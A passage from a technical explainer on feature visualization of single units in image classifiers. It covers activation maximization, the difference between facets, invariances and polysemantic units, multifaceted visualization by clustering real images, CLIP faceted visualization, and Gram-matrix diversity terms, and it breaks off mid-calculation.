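# Diversity objectives and multifaceted visualization of single units

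## Why one optimized image can hide what a unit responds to

A neural network that classifies photographs ends in a row of units, one for each class. A unit is a single computing element, and its output, the activation, is one number. In a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes, one of these units stands for "grocery store". Its activation should be high for both a close-up of rows of apples and a storefront seen from the parking lot, though the two pictures share almost no colors or outlines.

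Feature visualization finds or makes pictures that show what a unit responds to. The standard technique starts from random noise and alters the image step by step until the unit's response stops rising, which gives one picture per unit. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) used the grocery store unit, among others, to argue that one picture is not enough. They reasoned that the technique doesn't specify which kind of grocery store picture to draw, so different regions of the image may develop into fragments of different kinds. Consistent with this, many images that earlier researchers published combined colors, scales and parts of objects that do not belong together.

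### Activation maximization

Most units sit in earlier layers than the class units, and in a convolutional network they have a layout in space. A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters at every position of its input, and all the units that apply the same filter form a channel. The fifth convolutional layer of the network that Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, examined has 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 units. Only part of the image can affect any one of these units, and that part is the unit's receptive field. (Much of the literature calls units "neurons", and sometimes gives the same name to a whole channel.)

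Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the optimization under the name activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Unlike training, which adjusts a network's weights, activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Starting from random pixel values, it repeatedly computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, which is how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to a fixed overall magnitude after each step, since otherwise the activation could grow simply because the pixel values did. They stopped when further steps barely increased the activation.

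Later work usually adds a penalty to the objective:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $a(x)$ is the unit's activation, and $R(x)$ is a regularization penalty that is larger for images unlike photographs. One such penalty adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. Without regularization, the search tends to end in high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognizable. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) illustrates this with a "bell pepper" unit. Neuroscientists have applied the same procedure to models of brain cells, and they call the resulting image the most exciting image, or MEI.

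The target $a(x)$ can be one unit or a whole channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, made most of their pictures with the channel as target. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, point out that an image optimized for a channel at all positions at once is shift-invariant by construction, so it cannot show whether any individual unit tolerates a shift. They therefore optimized single units, with images exactly the size of the receptive field.

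### Facets, invariances and polysemantic units

A unit can respond strongly to more than one image for quite different reasons, and the vocabulary for this is easy to blur.

A facet is one of the distinct kinds of image that a unit responds to strongly. For the bell pepper unit, Nguyen and colleagues found facets that included a lone red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, and green peppers still on the plant, all of which show the same kind of object.

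An invariance is a continuous range of changes to the image, such as shifts of a few pixels or rotations of a few degrees, that leave the response nearly as high as before. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) contrast invariance with selectivity, by which they mean the particular features that draw the greatest response.

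A polysemantic unit responds to several features with no evident common property. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The unit's optimized images contain recognizable whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which is evidence against it responding to some subtle curve or sheen that cats and cars share. Another unit in the same network responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. Olah and colleagues count both units as multifaceted and treat the polysemantic one as a special case.

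The line between an invariance and a set of facets is less firm than the line between facets and unrelated concepts. A dog's head that turns from profile to full face passes through every pose in between, so two photographs that look like two facets may be two points along a single invariance. No path that a person would find natural connects a cat's face to a car. But whether two concepts are unrelated is partly a human judgment. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey mostly about language models, allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no words. Their formal definition of a polysemantic unit requires that two distinct concepts each produce a large activation, and that interventions on those activations change the network's behavior with respect to both. Pictures can provide evidence for the first requirement, but testing the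 second takes an experiment on the network. Partly because so many units turn out to be polysemantic, researchers have increasingly moved from studying single units to studying patterns of activity across a layer.

One optimized image is compatible with all of these cases, and also with a unit that responds only to a single rigid pattern. The reason is easiest to see in an example from vision science, where the correct answer is known in advance.

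### Simple and complex cells

In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, recording from the primary visual cortex of cats, distinguished two types of neuron that respond to edges and stripes. The standard test image for both is a Gabor patch, a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out toward its edges. The stripes have an orientation, a spacing, and a phase, which is where the light and dark bars fall. A simple cell responds only if all three are right. If the light and dark bars trade places, its response collapses, even though the orientation and spacing haven't changed. A complex cell also needs the right orientation and spacing but responds at any phase, a property called phase invariance.

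Cadena and colleagues used models of simple and complex cells to show what activation maximization would produce for each. A good model of a simple cell is a linear filter followed by a threshold. It multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, by a Gabor-shaped template, adds up the products, and sets any negative total to zero. There are two models of complex cells, and they differ in an important way.

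In the energy model, the cell has two Gabor filters whose phases differ by 90 degrees, and it adds the squares of their outputs. For a patch of phase $\varphi$ the outputs are, near enough, $A\cos\varphi$ and $A\sin\varphi$, and since

$$(A\cos\varphi)^2 + (A\sin\varphi)^2 = A^2,$$

the response is the same at every phase. Hubel and Wiesel's own proposal was that a complex cell pools several simple cells that have different best phases. If those simple cells are spaced a little unevenly, or if some have stronger connections than others, the pooled response ripples as the phase changes. In the case that Cadena and colleagues plotted, it never fell below 80 percent of its maximum. By any reasonable standard that cell is phase-invariant. Yet a ripple has a highest point, so there is exactly one best image, and gradient ascent climbs to it. The result is a single Gabor patch, which is also what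 the simple cell yields. Someone who had only the two pictures would conclude that the cells do the same job.

The perfect energy model is the exception because it responds equally to every phase. Searches from different starting points should therefore stop at different phases, and a handful of them would expose the invariance. But this works only if the invariance is exact, and we should expect at least slight irregularities in anything grown or trained. In *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, for instance, a simulated complex cell drew on simple cells that together covered all phases, yet its response still varied slightly with phase. Ding and colleagues, working with a model fitted to recordings from mouse visual cortex, found that 10,228 neurons formed a continuum, with simulated simple cells at one end and simulated complex cells at the other.

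Artificial units have the same problem. In *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* (2010), Le, Ngiam and colleagues took a unit from a one-layer network trained on small grayscale photographs and found that its best image resembled a Gabor filter. They then changed this image in the directions that reduced the activation least. The pattern shifted, rotated and changed size, and none of these tolerances was visible in the best image. Some units with random weights also had striped best images, so a trained and an untrained unit can look alike if we compare only their best images. The changes that these random units tolerated, however, were messy and often fitted no recognizable type.

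### Restarting from random noise

The natural remedy is to run the optimization again from different random noise and see whether it produces a different image. Yosinski and colleagues expected the variation among these images to provide information about a unit's invariances.

The earliest evidence suggested that one optimized image might be enough. Erhan and colleagues had trained two kinds of network on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. For each unit they examined, they ran activation maximization from nine random starts. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of the image and could easily have many separate peaks. They concluded that the response "appears to be unimodal", or at least that the search reliably found the same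 maximum. Nguyen and colleagues reported this result in 2016 when they introduced their own method for finding facets, and in their 2019 survey they described convergence to similar images as frequent.

The original finding is narrower than that history suggests. When Erhan and colleagues enlarged the photographic patches to 20 pixels square, the search no longer converged on a single optimum, and they suspected that their success had depended on simple images. The networks that people now visualize take far larger inputs, so random restarts can give different pictures, but they do not guarantee coverage of the range of images a unit responds to. In the test by Cadena and colleagues on the pooled complex cell, four of six random starts ended at the single best patch, although every other phase would have driven the cell almost as well.

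A likely reason is that some peaks have larger basins of attraction than others. A peak's basin is the set of starting images from which the climb ends at that peak, so a random start is more likely to fall in a large basin than in a small one. When Nguyen and colleagues started optimization for the bell pepper unit from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper, it still seemed to produce a whole pepper. They offered several explanations, and their experiment does not decide among them. These peppers all share shiny skin and color, so the starting image may have too little influence; the network may never have learned to connect stuffing with the class; or whole peppers, which are much more common in the training photographs, may have a larger basin with steeper slopes. If the last explanation is right, more restarts from noise would mostly produce more whole peppers.

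The habit of reporting only the strongest result makes the problem worse, because it discards any variety the restarts found. Erhan and colleagues noted that a researcher who finds several optima could average them, keep the strongest, or show them all. In their main comparisons, they kept the strongest of nine results, which is a sensible way to get the best single image.

### Looking at real images instead

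Another way to study a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. *Feature Visualization* credits this approach with greater variety. Real photographs come in many kinds and can be sampled at every level of activation, whereas optimization generally returns one extreme case. The photographs may also reveal a second kind of stimulus that the optimization missed.

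Inspecting only the nine photographs with the highest activations, a common practice, may also miss some of what a unit responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel for which all nine show human faces. When they ran their software on other pictures, the channel also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion. Another channel had dog faces in its top nine but also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. The top nine contained no flowers, but the optimized images showed traces of them, so in that case the optimized images were the better guide to the unit's variety.

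A longer list of photographs helps with this problem but doesn't show what in them activates the unit. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey that if a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, nobody can tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch is responsible. The photographs of stuffed peppers raise the same doubt. They belong to the bell pepper class and could be grouped as a facet, but the unit may be responding to the skin and ignoring the stuffing. Optimization does better here because, apart from the effects of the penalty, everything in an optimized image arose in a process meant to raise the activation.

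Even a large image collection may contain few of the images that strongly activate a unit. Ding and colleagues screened more than 41 million crops of natural photographs, over thirty times the number of images in the ImageNet training set, for crops that would drive a neuron in their model of mouse neurons to at least 85 percent of its response to its MEI. Only 0.006 percent did, and for almost two thirds of the neurons the search found no more than 20 such crops. These crops resembled images that the team had synthesized for the same neurons, but they varied less. The responses are predictions from a model, and cells in mouse visual cortex may be more selective than many units in an image classifier.

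Optimized images show what causes a unit to respond more clearly than photographs do, but they are less varied. Researchers have tried to get both clarity and variety, some by starting the optimization from averages of clustered photographs, and others by adding a diversity term that favors batches of images that differ from one another.

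## Taking the facets from groups of real images

An ImageNet class contains different kinds of photographs. Some pictures of pool tables show a few balls close up on green felt, and others show a whole table in a dark room. If a program can sort the photographs into such groups, a researcher can use each group to guide a separate optimization and get one optimized image per group.

### Masking part of the network

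Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, made the earliest attempt of this kind that Nguyen and colleagues knew of. They used an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, called fc6, fc7 and fc8. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes input from every unit in the layer below, so the units have no positions in the image. The last layer, fc8, holds the thousand class units. The layer below it, fc7, has 4,096 units, whose activations together form a description of the image, usually called its code. Photographs with similar fc7 codes tend to show similar things, and earlier researchers had used the codes to retrieve related pictures.

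Wei and colleagues clustered the fc7 codes of a class's training photographs and called each cluster a "style". An fc7 unit outputs zero when its total input is negative, so for a given image some units are on and the rest are off. From each style they took only this on/off pattern, as a mask with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. They then ran activation maximization on the class unit with this mask applied.

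The effect is easy to write down, because a class unit's activation is a weighted sum of the fc7 activations (plus a constant). If $h_i$ is the activation of fc7 unit $i$ and $v_i$ is the weight of its connection to the class unit, the sum is $\sum_i v_i h_i$. With the style's mask $m$ it becomes, in effect,

$$\sum_i m_i\, v_i\, h_i, \qquad m_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

A unit that is off in the style adds nothing to the sum, and no gradient reaches the pixels through it. Different masks produced images of the same class that varied in scale, viewing angle, color, condition or content.

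Masks elsewhere in the network gave other kinds of variation. When Wei and colleagues let through only part of the spatial grid at the last convolutional layer, images for the "terrier" unit showed dog heads wherever the grid was open, while images for the "monastery" unit showed domes near the top, doors near the bottom and windows in between. They also applied random masks to fc6 and fc7 and ran each from two random starts. Changing the mask altered the object's style more than changing the start did. This demonstration used only a handful of pictures, but it is consistent with the poor record of random restarts.

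In the experiment on styles, Wei and colleagues use the class score as the objective throughout, and the cluster affects the optimization only through its mask. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, inaccurately describes them as clustering the activations and then "optimizing for the cluster centroids", the averages of each cluster's members. Wei and colleagues do give an objective that pulls an image toward a target code, but they use it to reconstruct a photograph from its activations.

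The difference affects what the images are evidence of. An image optimized toward a centroid would have to match the strength of all 4,096 activations, including those with no bearing on the class, so it would mostly show what fc7 encodes about that group of photographs. A mask only determines which fc7 units can be active, and the search can raise any of those as long as doing so increases the class score. The resulting image is therefore evidence about the class unit. But a network with many of its units forced off is not quite the network under study, and an image that scores well with the mask may score less well without it. Running the finished image through the intact network would check this.

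Wei and colleagues also observed that, because the class units are linear in fc7, any weighted average of two codes whose top class is "orange" also has "orange" as its top class. The styles, or facets, of a class are therefore at most denser patches inside one convex region, with no other classes between them, although some of the codes between the patches may correspond to no image. A clustering program will divide such a region whether or not it contains natural groups.

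Nguyen and colleagues objected that the masks showed only two facets per class unit, with no systematic way to find the rest. The count is slightly unfair, since Wei and colleagues used three styles of Angora cat when they repainted the head of a Persian cat in a photograph. But Wei and colleagues gave little detail about the clustering and had no procedure meant to find everything a unit responds to.

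### Starting from an average photograph

Nguyen and colleagues changed only the optimization's starting image. They reasoned that random noise does not determine which facet will develop, so starting from an image that already resembles one facet should make that facet more likely. Their network was a close variant of the one Wei and colleagues used.

They recorded the fc7 code, a list of 4,096 numbers, for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in the bell pepper class. They cut each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most and discards the others. t-SNE then placed each photograph as a point on a flat map, with similar codes close together. Finally, they used k-means to divide the points on the map into $k = 10$ clusters. K-means repeatedly assigns every point to the nearest cluster center, then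 moves each center to the average of its points.

For each cluster, they took the 15 photographs nearest the center and averaged them pixel by pixel. The result is a blur of color with faint outlines. Activation maximization for the bell pepper unit then started from this blur. They also tried using a single photograph and averaging 50, 100 or 200. They report that 15 worked best but don't show the comparison.

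The optimization was standard, except that after each step they replaced the image with a smoother one close to it. The objective had no term keeping the image near its starting point, so the blurry starting image affected the result only by setting where the search began.

The method produced one picture for each of the ten clusters. These included a single red pepper, a group of red peppers, green peppers on the plant, yellow peppers, green peppers on a cutting board and green peppers against a dark background. For a cluster of stuffed peppers, the method failed to produce a matching picture.

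Other class units gave more striking sets. The "movie theater" set showed rows of seats facing a stage and the front of the building by day and by night. The "convertible" set showed cars of several colors, from the front and from behind. Bow ties appeared alone on a white background, on one person, on two people and on cats. The "fishing reel" set ranged from close-ups of the reel to reels lying next to fish and people fishing at sea. These differences go beyond small shifts or rotations of one pattern, and a single optimized image could hardly have suggested them.

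The network did not always rank the intended class first. For two of the grocery store images, its top labels were custard apple and fig, and grocery store came second. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, many of which show little except rows of produce and could just as well be labeled as the fruit. They add that optimization without regularization would surely have put grocery store first. The starting image and the smoothing evidently kept the result close to real pictures of fruit, which made it less specific to the unit. A set made this way can therefore include pictures that activate the unit less than the others do, and a viewer can't tell which ones from the pictures alone.

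For class units, Nguyen and colleagues used every training image with the right label, however strongly or weakly it activated the unit. The clusters for the "bell pepper" unit are therefore kinds of photograph that ImageNet's labelers labeled "bell pepper". Only the last step, the optimization, can test whether the unit responds to each kind.

### Hidden units

A unit in the middle of the network has no class, so there is no ready-made set of photographs to cluster. For each such unit, Nguyen and colleagues ran the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set through the network and kept the 1,000 that activated the unit most. If the unit had a small receptive field, they kept only the patch of each image that fell within it. The code came from the unit's own layer. In a convolutional layer, it consisted of the activations of all the channels at the unit's position, or 384 numbers in the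 third layer. The rest of the procedure stayed the same.

One thousand images are 2 percent of the validation set, far more than the customary top nine. Much shorter lists, between 0.05 and 0.3 percent of the set, did not improve the pictures. The longer list gives rarer kinds of image a chance to form a cluster. But it includes images by rank, with no minimum activation, so the lowest-ranked images for a very selective unit may barely activate it.

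The pictures changed with depth. In the first two layers Nguyen and colleagues saw no noticeable facets. From the third layer on the pictures for one unit began to differ, at first slightly, in rotation, pose and color. Higher up they differed in the number of objects and finally in the kind of scene, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face as against a pair of ostriches seen from far away. The authors connect this with the familiar finding that units in higher layers tolerate larger changes to the image. (Many units in fc6 and fc7 were an exception, since their pictures seemed to blend different objects.)

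The first-layer result could hardly have been different, because a first-layer unit is a linear filter followed by a threshold, like the model of a simple cell, and at a fixed overall contrast such a unit has exactly one best image. The trend in the later layers is plausible, but the evidence for it is a set of examples that the authors picked by hand to show variety. They did not measure how different the facets were at each layer. They also go further in the introduction than these examples do, stating that units at all levels are multifaceted, although the caption to the pictures exempts the first two layers.

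### What the starting image contributes

It isn't obvious why starting from a blurry image works so well, since the optimization is free to leave it at once and does redraw section after section of the image. In an experiment that helps explain this, Nguyen and colleagues mixed two photographs of the same class from different clusters in changing proportions, producing a series of eight intermediate images that fade from one photograph into the other. They then ran activation maximization from every image in the series.

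For ostriches, the series ran from a large head against a blue sky to a group of birds on a grassy plain. The optimized images showed one or the other, even when the search started from a mix of the two. We would expect this if each facet has its own peak and basin of attraction, and it is the paper's best evidence that the facets are separate for the purposes of optimization.

But an optimization that started in one facet did not always end in it. In the fishing reel class, the series ran between a fisherman against water and sky and a fish on grass. The two images nearest the photograph of the fisherman showed a close-up of a reel, the most common kind of picture in the class, instead of the expected fisherman. The fisherman appeared only from the third image on. The authors could not explain this. At the other end of the series, the optimization added more fish instead of reels, although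 the target was the reel unit. In the bell pepper class, as we have seen, stuffed and cut-open peppers turned into whole ones.

So the starting image biases the search but doesn't control where it ends, and the search can miss a facet with a small basin of attraction. If no picture of an expected kind appears, the unit may still respond to that kind.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for why the blurred average is a useful starting point. One is that the average fixes the rough layout of colors, such as brown below and pale above, and the optimization fills in an object that suits it. The other is that the average still contains a translucent copy of each of the 15 photographs, and the optimization recovers one or a few of them. Their observations favor the first explanation. When they started from a single real photograph of ostriches, the optimization completely redrew the birds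 and changed their number. When they started from an average, the color scheme survived, but the milk can and the cheeseburger came out smaller than their outlines in the blur. If the optimization were recovering the photographs, it should have followed those outlines more closely. Nguyen and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

If the result depends mostly on the initial layout of colors, an optimized image that starts from a blurred average of photographs inherits some of their incidental content, which optimized images were supposed to avoid. Nguyen and colleagues note that their backgrounds look right, underwater or beneath a clear sky, where earlier methods gave much the same background to every class. They take this as a sign that the network has learned the global structure and context of its classes. They may be right, but a background that started blue would also stay blue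 if its color had no effect on the unit's activation, because nothing in the objective would push it to change. The evidence is stronger for the main object, since the optimization visibly redrew it. Testing the background would require changing its color in the finished image and seeing whether the activation falls.

The search can drift out of the intended facet, most clearly in fc6 and fc7, where starting images as different as an average photocopier and an average truck could produce much the same yellow dog. One could try to prevent this with a penalty that grows as the image's fc7 code moves away from that of the mean image. Nguyen and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and saw no improvement, but they give no details, so it's hard to know how much to make of the result. One possible reason is that the mean image's code differs from the average of the individual photographs'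 codes. The mean image is a blur, unlike anything in the training data, so its code may lie far from the facet that the penalty is supposed to protect.

### How many facets are there?

The procedure returns ten pictures because Nguyen and colleagues set $k$ to 10. K-means divides the points into $k$ clusters even if they form one even cloud. Nguyen and colleagues called how to identify the true number of facets automatically an important open question. They also suspected that some of their clusters were not real groups. They wrote that the largest cluster in a class may hold the most typical photographs, or may be a shapeless remainder that k-means could not subdivide.

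A map made with t-SNE seems to help here, because on such maps the groups often stand visibly apart. Unfortunately the gaps are poor evidence. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed why, and the core of their argument is short. For each point $i$, t-SNE works out how likely every other point $j$ is to be its neighbor:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\left(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\!\left(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

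Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two points in the original data and $\sigma_i$ sets how wide a neighborhood counts. The program then looks for positions on the map that give similar neighbor probabilities. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels, so the probabilities and the map do not change. But if $C$ is large, all the points become almost equally far from one another and the clusters almost disappear from the data. Any map with well-separated groups could therefore also have come from a dataset with hardly any separation.

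Bergam and colleagues built such a dataset from measurements of 2,638 cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the original. Conversely, they found that two nearly identical datasets can give quite different maps. In one example, after they added a single point midway between two real clusters, the map no longer showed two groups.

This is less of a problem for the individual pictures than for the number of groups and the gaps between them. In the constructed dataset each point kept the same neighbors in the same order, and other researchers have proved that t-SNE displays clusters that are sufficiently well separated in the data. The 15 photographs around a center therefore probably resemble one another, which is all the averaging step requires. But such a map doesn't establish that a unit has seven facets, or that two facets are distinct rather than parts of one continuum.

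Later methods choose the number from the data. A common yardstick is the silhouette score, which compares how close a point is to its own group and to the nearest other group. For point $i$,

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}},$$

where $a(i)$ is the average distance to the other members of its group and $b(i)$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means tight groups far apart, and a value near 0 means groups that touch. One can cluster the images several times, with different numbers of groups, and keep the number that has the highest average score.

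*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) groups the patches of photographs that activate a unit most. It describes each patch by the average activation of every channel in the layer below, merges similar patches step by step into larger groups, and uses the silhouette score to choose how many groups to keep. Computing distances from the activations themselves avoids the distortions of a flat map. But the silhouette score is defined only for two or more groups, so it cannot by itself show that a unit has just one facet.

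*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses a clustering program called HDBSCAN, which finds regions where points are densely packed. It infers the number of clusters and leaves stray points unassigned. An earlier method, PURE, clustered with k-means, which forces every point into one of a preset number of groups. With HDBSCAN, the user still has to choose the minimum cluster size.

The more interesting change in *DUNE* is in what the program clusters. Nguyen and colleagues grouped photographs by their whole fc7 code, which records a good deal that a particular class unit may never use. Bağcı and colleagues multiply each activation in the layer below by the weight of its connection to the unit,

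$$c = W_u \odot q,$$

where $q$ holds the activations of the layer below, $W_u$ holds the unit's incoming weights, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The entries of $c$ show how much each lower unit contributed to the response. They rescale every such vector to the same length, so that only the pattern of contributions counts, and cluster the patterns.

Clustering by contributions could separate two of the explanations that Nguyen and colleagues had to leave open for the stuffed peppers. Suppose that some fc7 units detect stuffing but have almost no weight in the bell pepper unit's sum. Photographs of stuffed peppers would then form a group when clustered by their fc7 codes, but not when clustered by their contributions, which would look like those of any other pepper. If the bell pepper unit did give weight to stuffing, the group would appear either way. Nobody seems to have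 run this test on that unit.

The approach assumes that different concepts reach the unit through different units one layer down. If two concepts have already merged in that lower layer, their contribution patterns will be similar, and the program will treat them as one. When the patterns form separate clusters, Bağcı and colleagues split the unit into subunits, one per cluster, whose activations add up exactly to the original unit's activation. Activation maximization can then be applied to each subunit without starting from an average photograph.

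### The verdict of 2017

The method of Nguyen and colleagues also left users to judge the quality of the pictures, and none of these later choices changes that. The researchers acknowledged that they judged quality by eye. They compared their method with earlier techniques on the classes shown in the earlier papers, which was a sensible guard against picking favorable ones, and left readers to judge the results. Their released code includes ten mean images each for the bell pepper and movie theater classes but not the program that computes them, so anyone who wants to try another class has to rebuild the clustering first.

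A year later, *Feature Visualization* briefly described the approach and said it "had limited success". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described no trial of their own, so this is the opinion of experienced practitioners, not a finding. It seems fair for hidden units, where many starts led to the same picture, but harsh for class units, given the movie theaters and the bow ties. They preferred to add a term to the objective that pushes several images apart. They conceded that methods starting from a dataset can split facets more naturally, and that their own term might not separate soccer balls cleanly from golf and tennis balls. But they were concerned that groups of photographs may reveal less about how the network behaves on other data. If a kind of image is missing from the collection, it forms no cluster, and the method has no starting point for it.

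### Steering toward a facet chosen in advance

By 2021, some researchers were studying units whose facets they could name before visualizing them. OpenAI had trained a model called CLIP on images and text from the internet so that a picture and its caption receive similar codes. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported that many units in CLIP's last convolutional layer respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. One unit responds to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, photographs of spiders, and images of the written word "spider". OpenAI's accompanying post, *multimodal neurons*, describes such units as extreme examples of multifaceted ones. Ordinary activation maximization tends to produce either an incoherent mixture of these forms or an image of only one.

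Their remedy, faceted feature visualization, starts from a theme that the researcher picks, such as faces or text. The researcher collects images of the theme and trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations of one of the network's lower layers and computes a weighted sum of them, to tell these images from ordinary photographs. The weights of the probe, $w$, record which lower-layer activations are typical of the theme. The optimization then maximizes

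$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\bigl(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\bigr).$$

Here $g$ maps the image $x$ to the activations of the lower layer, and $f$ maps those activations to the response of the unit under study, so the first term is plain activation maximization. In the second term, $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the response with respect to the lower-layer activations, which is large for activations that strongly affect the response and near zero for those that don't. For each lower-layer activation, the second term multiplies how strong the activation is, how much the response depends on it, and how typical it is of the theme, then sums these products.

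Why not simply add the probe's own score, $w^{\top} g(x)$, and reward the image for looking like a face? Goh and colleagues tried that and got much worse pictures. They believe that the gradient acts as a filter, which removes activations that have nothing to do with the unit. A simplified case makes their explanation concrete. Suppose that the unit's response is just a weighted sum of the lower-layer activations, $f = \sum_i v_i g_i$. The gradient with respect to $g_i$ is then $v_i$, and the two objectives become

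$$\sum_i v_i\,(1 + w_i)\,g_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i (v_i + w_i)\,g_i .$$

The sum on the right uses the probe's plain score, so it rewards an activation that is typical of faces even if $v_i$ is zero and the unit doesn't depend on that activation. The search would then draw a face for any unit. The sum on the left gives such an activation no reward, because the theme can only strengthen or weaken what the unit already depends on.

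Written this way, the method closely resembles the masks that Wei and colleagues used first. They multiplied each term of the class unit's sum by 0 or 1, depending on whether the fc7 unit was on in a style. Goh and colleagues instead multiply each term by $1 + w_i$, a graded factor learned from labeled examples. In the same simplified case, the product $g \odot \nabla f$ is exactly the vector of contributions that *DUNE* clusters, so both methods share the same idea of how a lower-layer feature contributes to a response. In a real network, $f$ is not linear, and its gradient changes with the image.

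The paper lists where the examples for most themes came from. The architecture, indoor and nature examples came from SUN397, a collection of labeled scenes, and the face examples came from two portrait collections. The pose examples came from the boxes around objects in another labeled dataset. OpenAI's post shows CLIP units under the headings text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature, along with an unsteered picture.

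This solves the problem with the starting images, since the pull toward the theme lasts through the whole optimization instead of acting only at the beginning. However, a probe can only find themes for which someone has gathered examples, while clusters of photographs can surprise the researcher, as the cats in bow ties presumably did. Because of the steering, a face in the picture is also weak evidence that the unit prefers faces. The first term is always present, and some lower-layer activations that matter to the unit will happen to be slightly facelike. A careful user would compare the unit's own response, $f(g(x))$ without the second term, across the themes and against the unsteered image.

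Clustering can also be combined with naming. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) clusters the image patches that strongly activate a unit, then uses CLIP to score each cluster against a fixed list of concepts, so that every cluster gets its own candidate names. People still supply the list, and a cluster that no listed concept describes well is given the closest matches anyway.

Goh and colleagues found it hard to make feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models and could not say why, so they concentrated on a middle-sized one. They also applied the product of activation and gradient, $g \odot \nabla f$, to a diversity term that Olah had developed earlier. That term compares the images in a batch by their activations in a lower layer, without using photographs or themes. When the team compared the images by $g \odot \nabla f$ instead, the pictures improved dramatically.

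## Pushing a batch of images apart with a Gram-matrix term

The diversity term that Goh and colleagues modified comes from *Feature Visualization*. Mordvintsev introduced it, and Olah refined its use. The researcher optimizes several images at once, with a penalty for similarity, rather than restarting the search and hoping for a new picture.

The result then depends on how the program measures similarity. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues mention cosine similarity between pixel values as one option, but leave open which measure to use and how different the images should be. A search can lower pixel similarity with trivial changes, such as moving the same dog's head twenty pixels to the left. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead compared the network's activations for the images, using a measure that ignores position.

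### How the term works

The measure used in the diversity term comes from style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting. Style transfer summarizes the painting's textures in Gram matrices and changes the photograph until its own Gram matrices match them. The diversity term instead uses Gram matrices to make images differ in texture.

The researcher first picks a layer at which to compare the images. For one image, let $f_i(p)$ be the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$ in that layer. The Gram matrix $G$ has a row and a column for every channel, and its entries are

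$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} f_i(p)\, f_j(p).$$

The diagonal entry $G_{ii}$ is the sum of channel $i$'s squared activations over all positions, so it measures how much of that channel's feature the whole image contains. The off-diagonal entry $G_{ij}$ is large if channels $i$ and $j$ are both strongly active at the same positions. Summing over positions discards the information about where in the image the activations occurred.

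A batch of $B$ images $x_1, \dots, x_B$ gives $B$ Gram matrices, which we can write $G^{(1)}, \dots, G^{(B)}$. The diversity term is

$$C = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n \neq m} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G^{(m)}) \cdot \operatorname{vec}(G^{(n)})}{\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G^{(m)}) \rVert \; \lVert \operatorname{vec}(G^{(n)}) \rVert}.$$

The indices $m$ and $n$ number the images, and $\operatorname{vec}$ flattens a matrix into a list of numbers. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the products, and the double bars give a list's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The fraction is the cosine similarity of two Gram matrices. It equals 1 if one matrix is a multiple of the other, and the minus sign makes similarity a penalty.

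The search then maximizes activation and diversity together:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{m} \bigl(a(x_m) - R(x_m)\bigr) + \lambda\, C,$$

where $a$ is the activation of the target, $R$ is the regularization penalty, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the diversity term. At every step, the gradient changes each image in a direction that activates the target more and makes the image less like the others in the batch. The images therefore have to develop together.

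A layer with two channels is enough to see what this measure rewards. Suppose one channel responds to curves and the other to fur. In the first image the curve channel has an activation of 2 at one position, the fur channel has an activation of 1 at another position, and everything else is zero. The diagonal of the Gram matrix is then (4, 1). The off-diagonal entries are zero, because the two channels are never active in the same place. The second image has the strengths reversed, so its diagonal is (1, 4). The cosine similarity is

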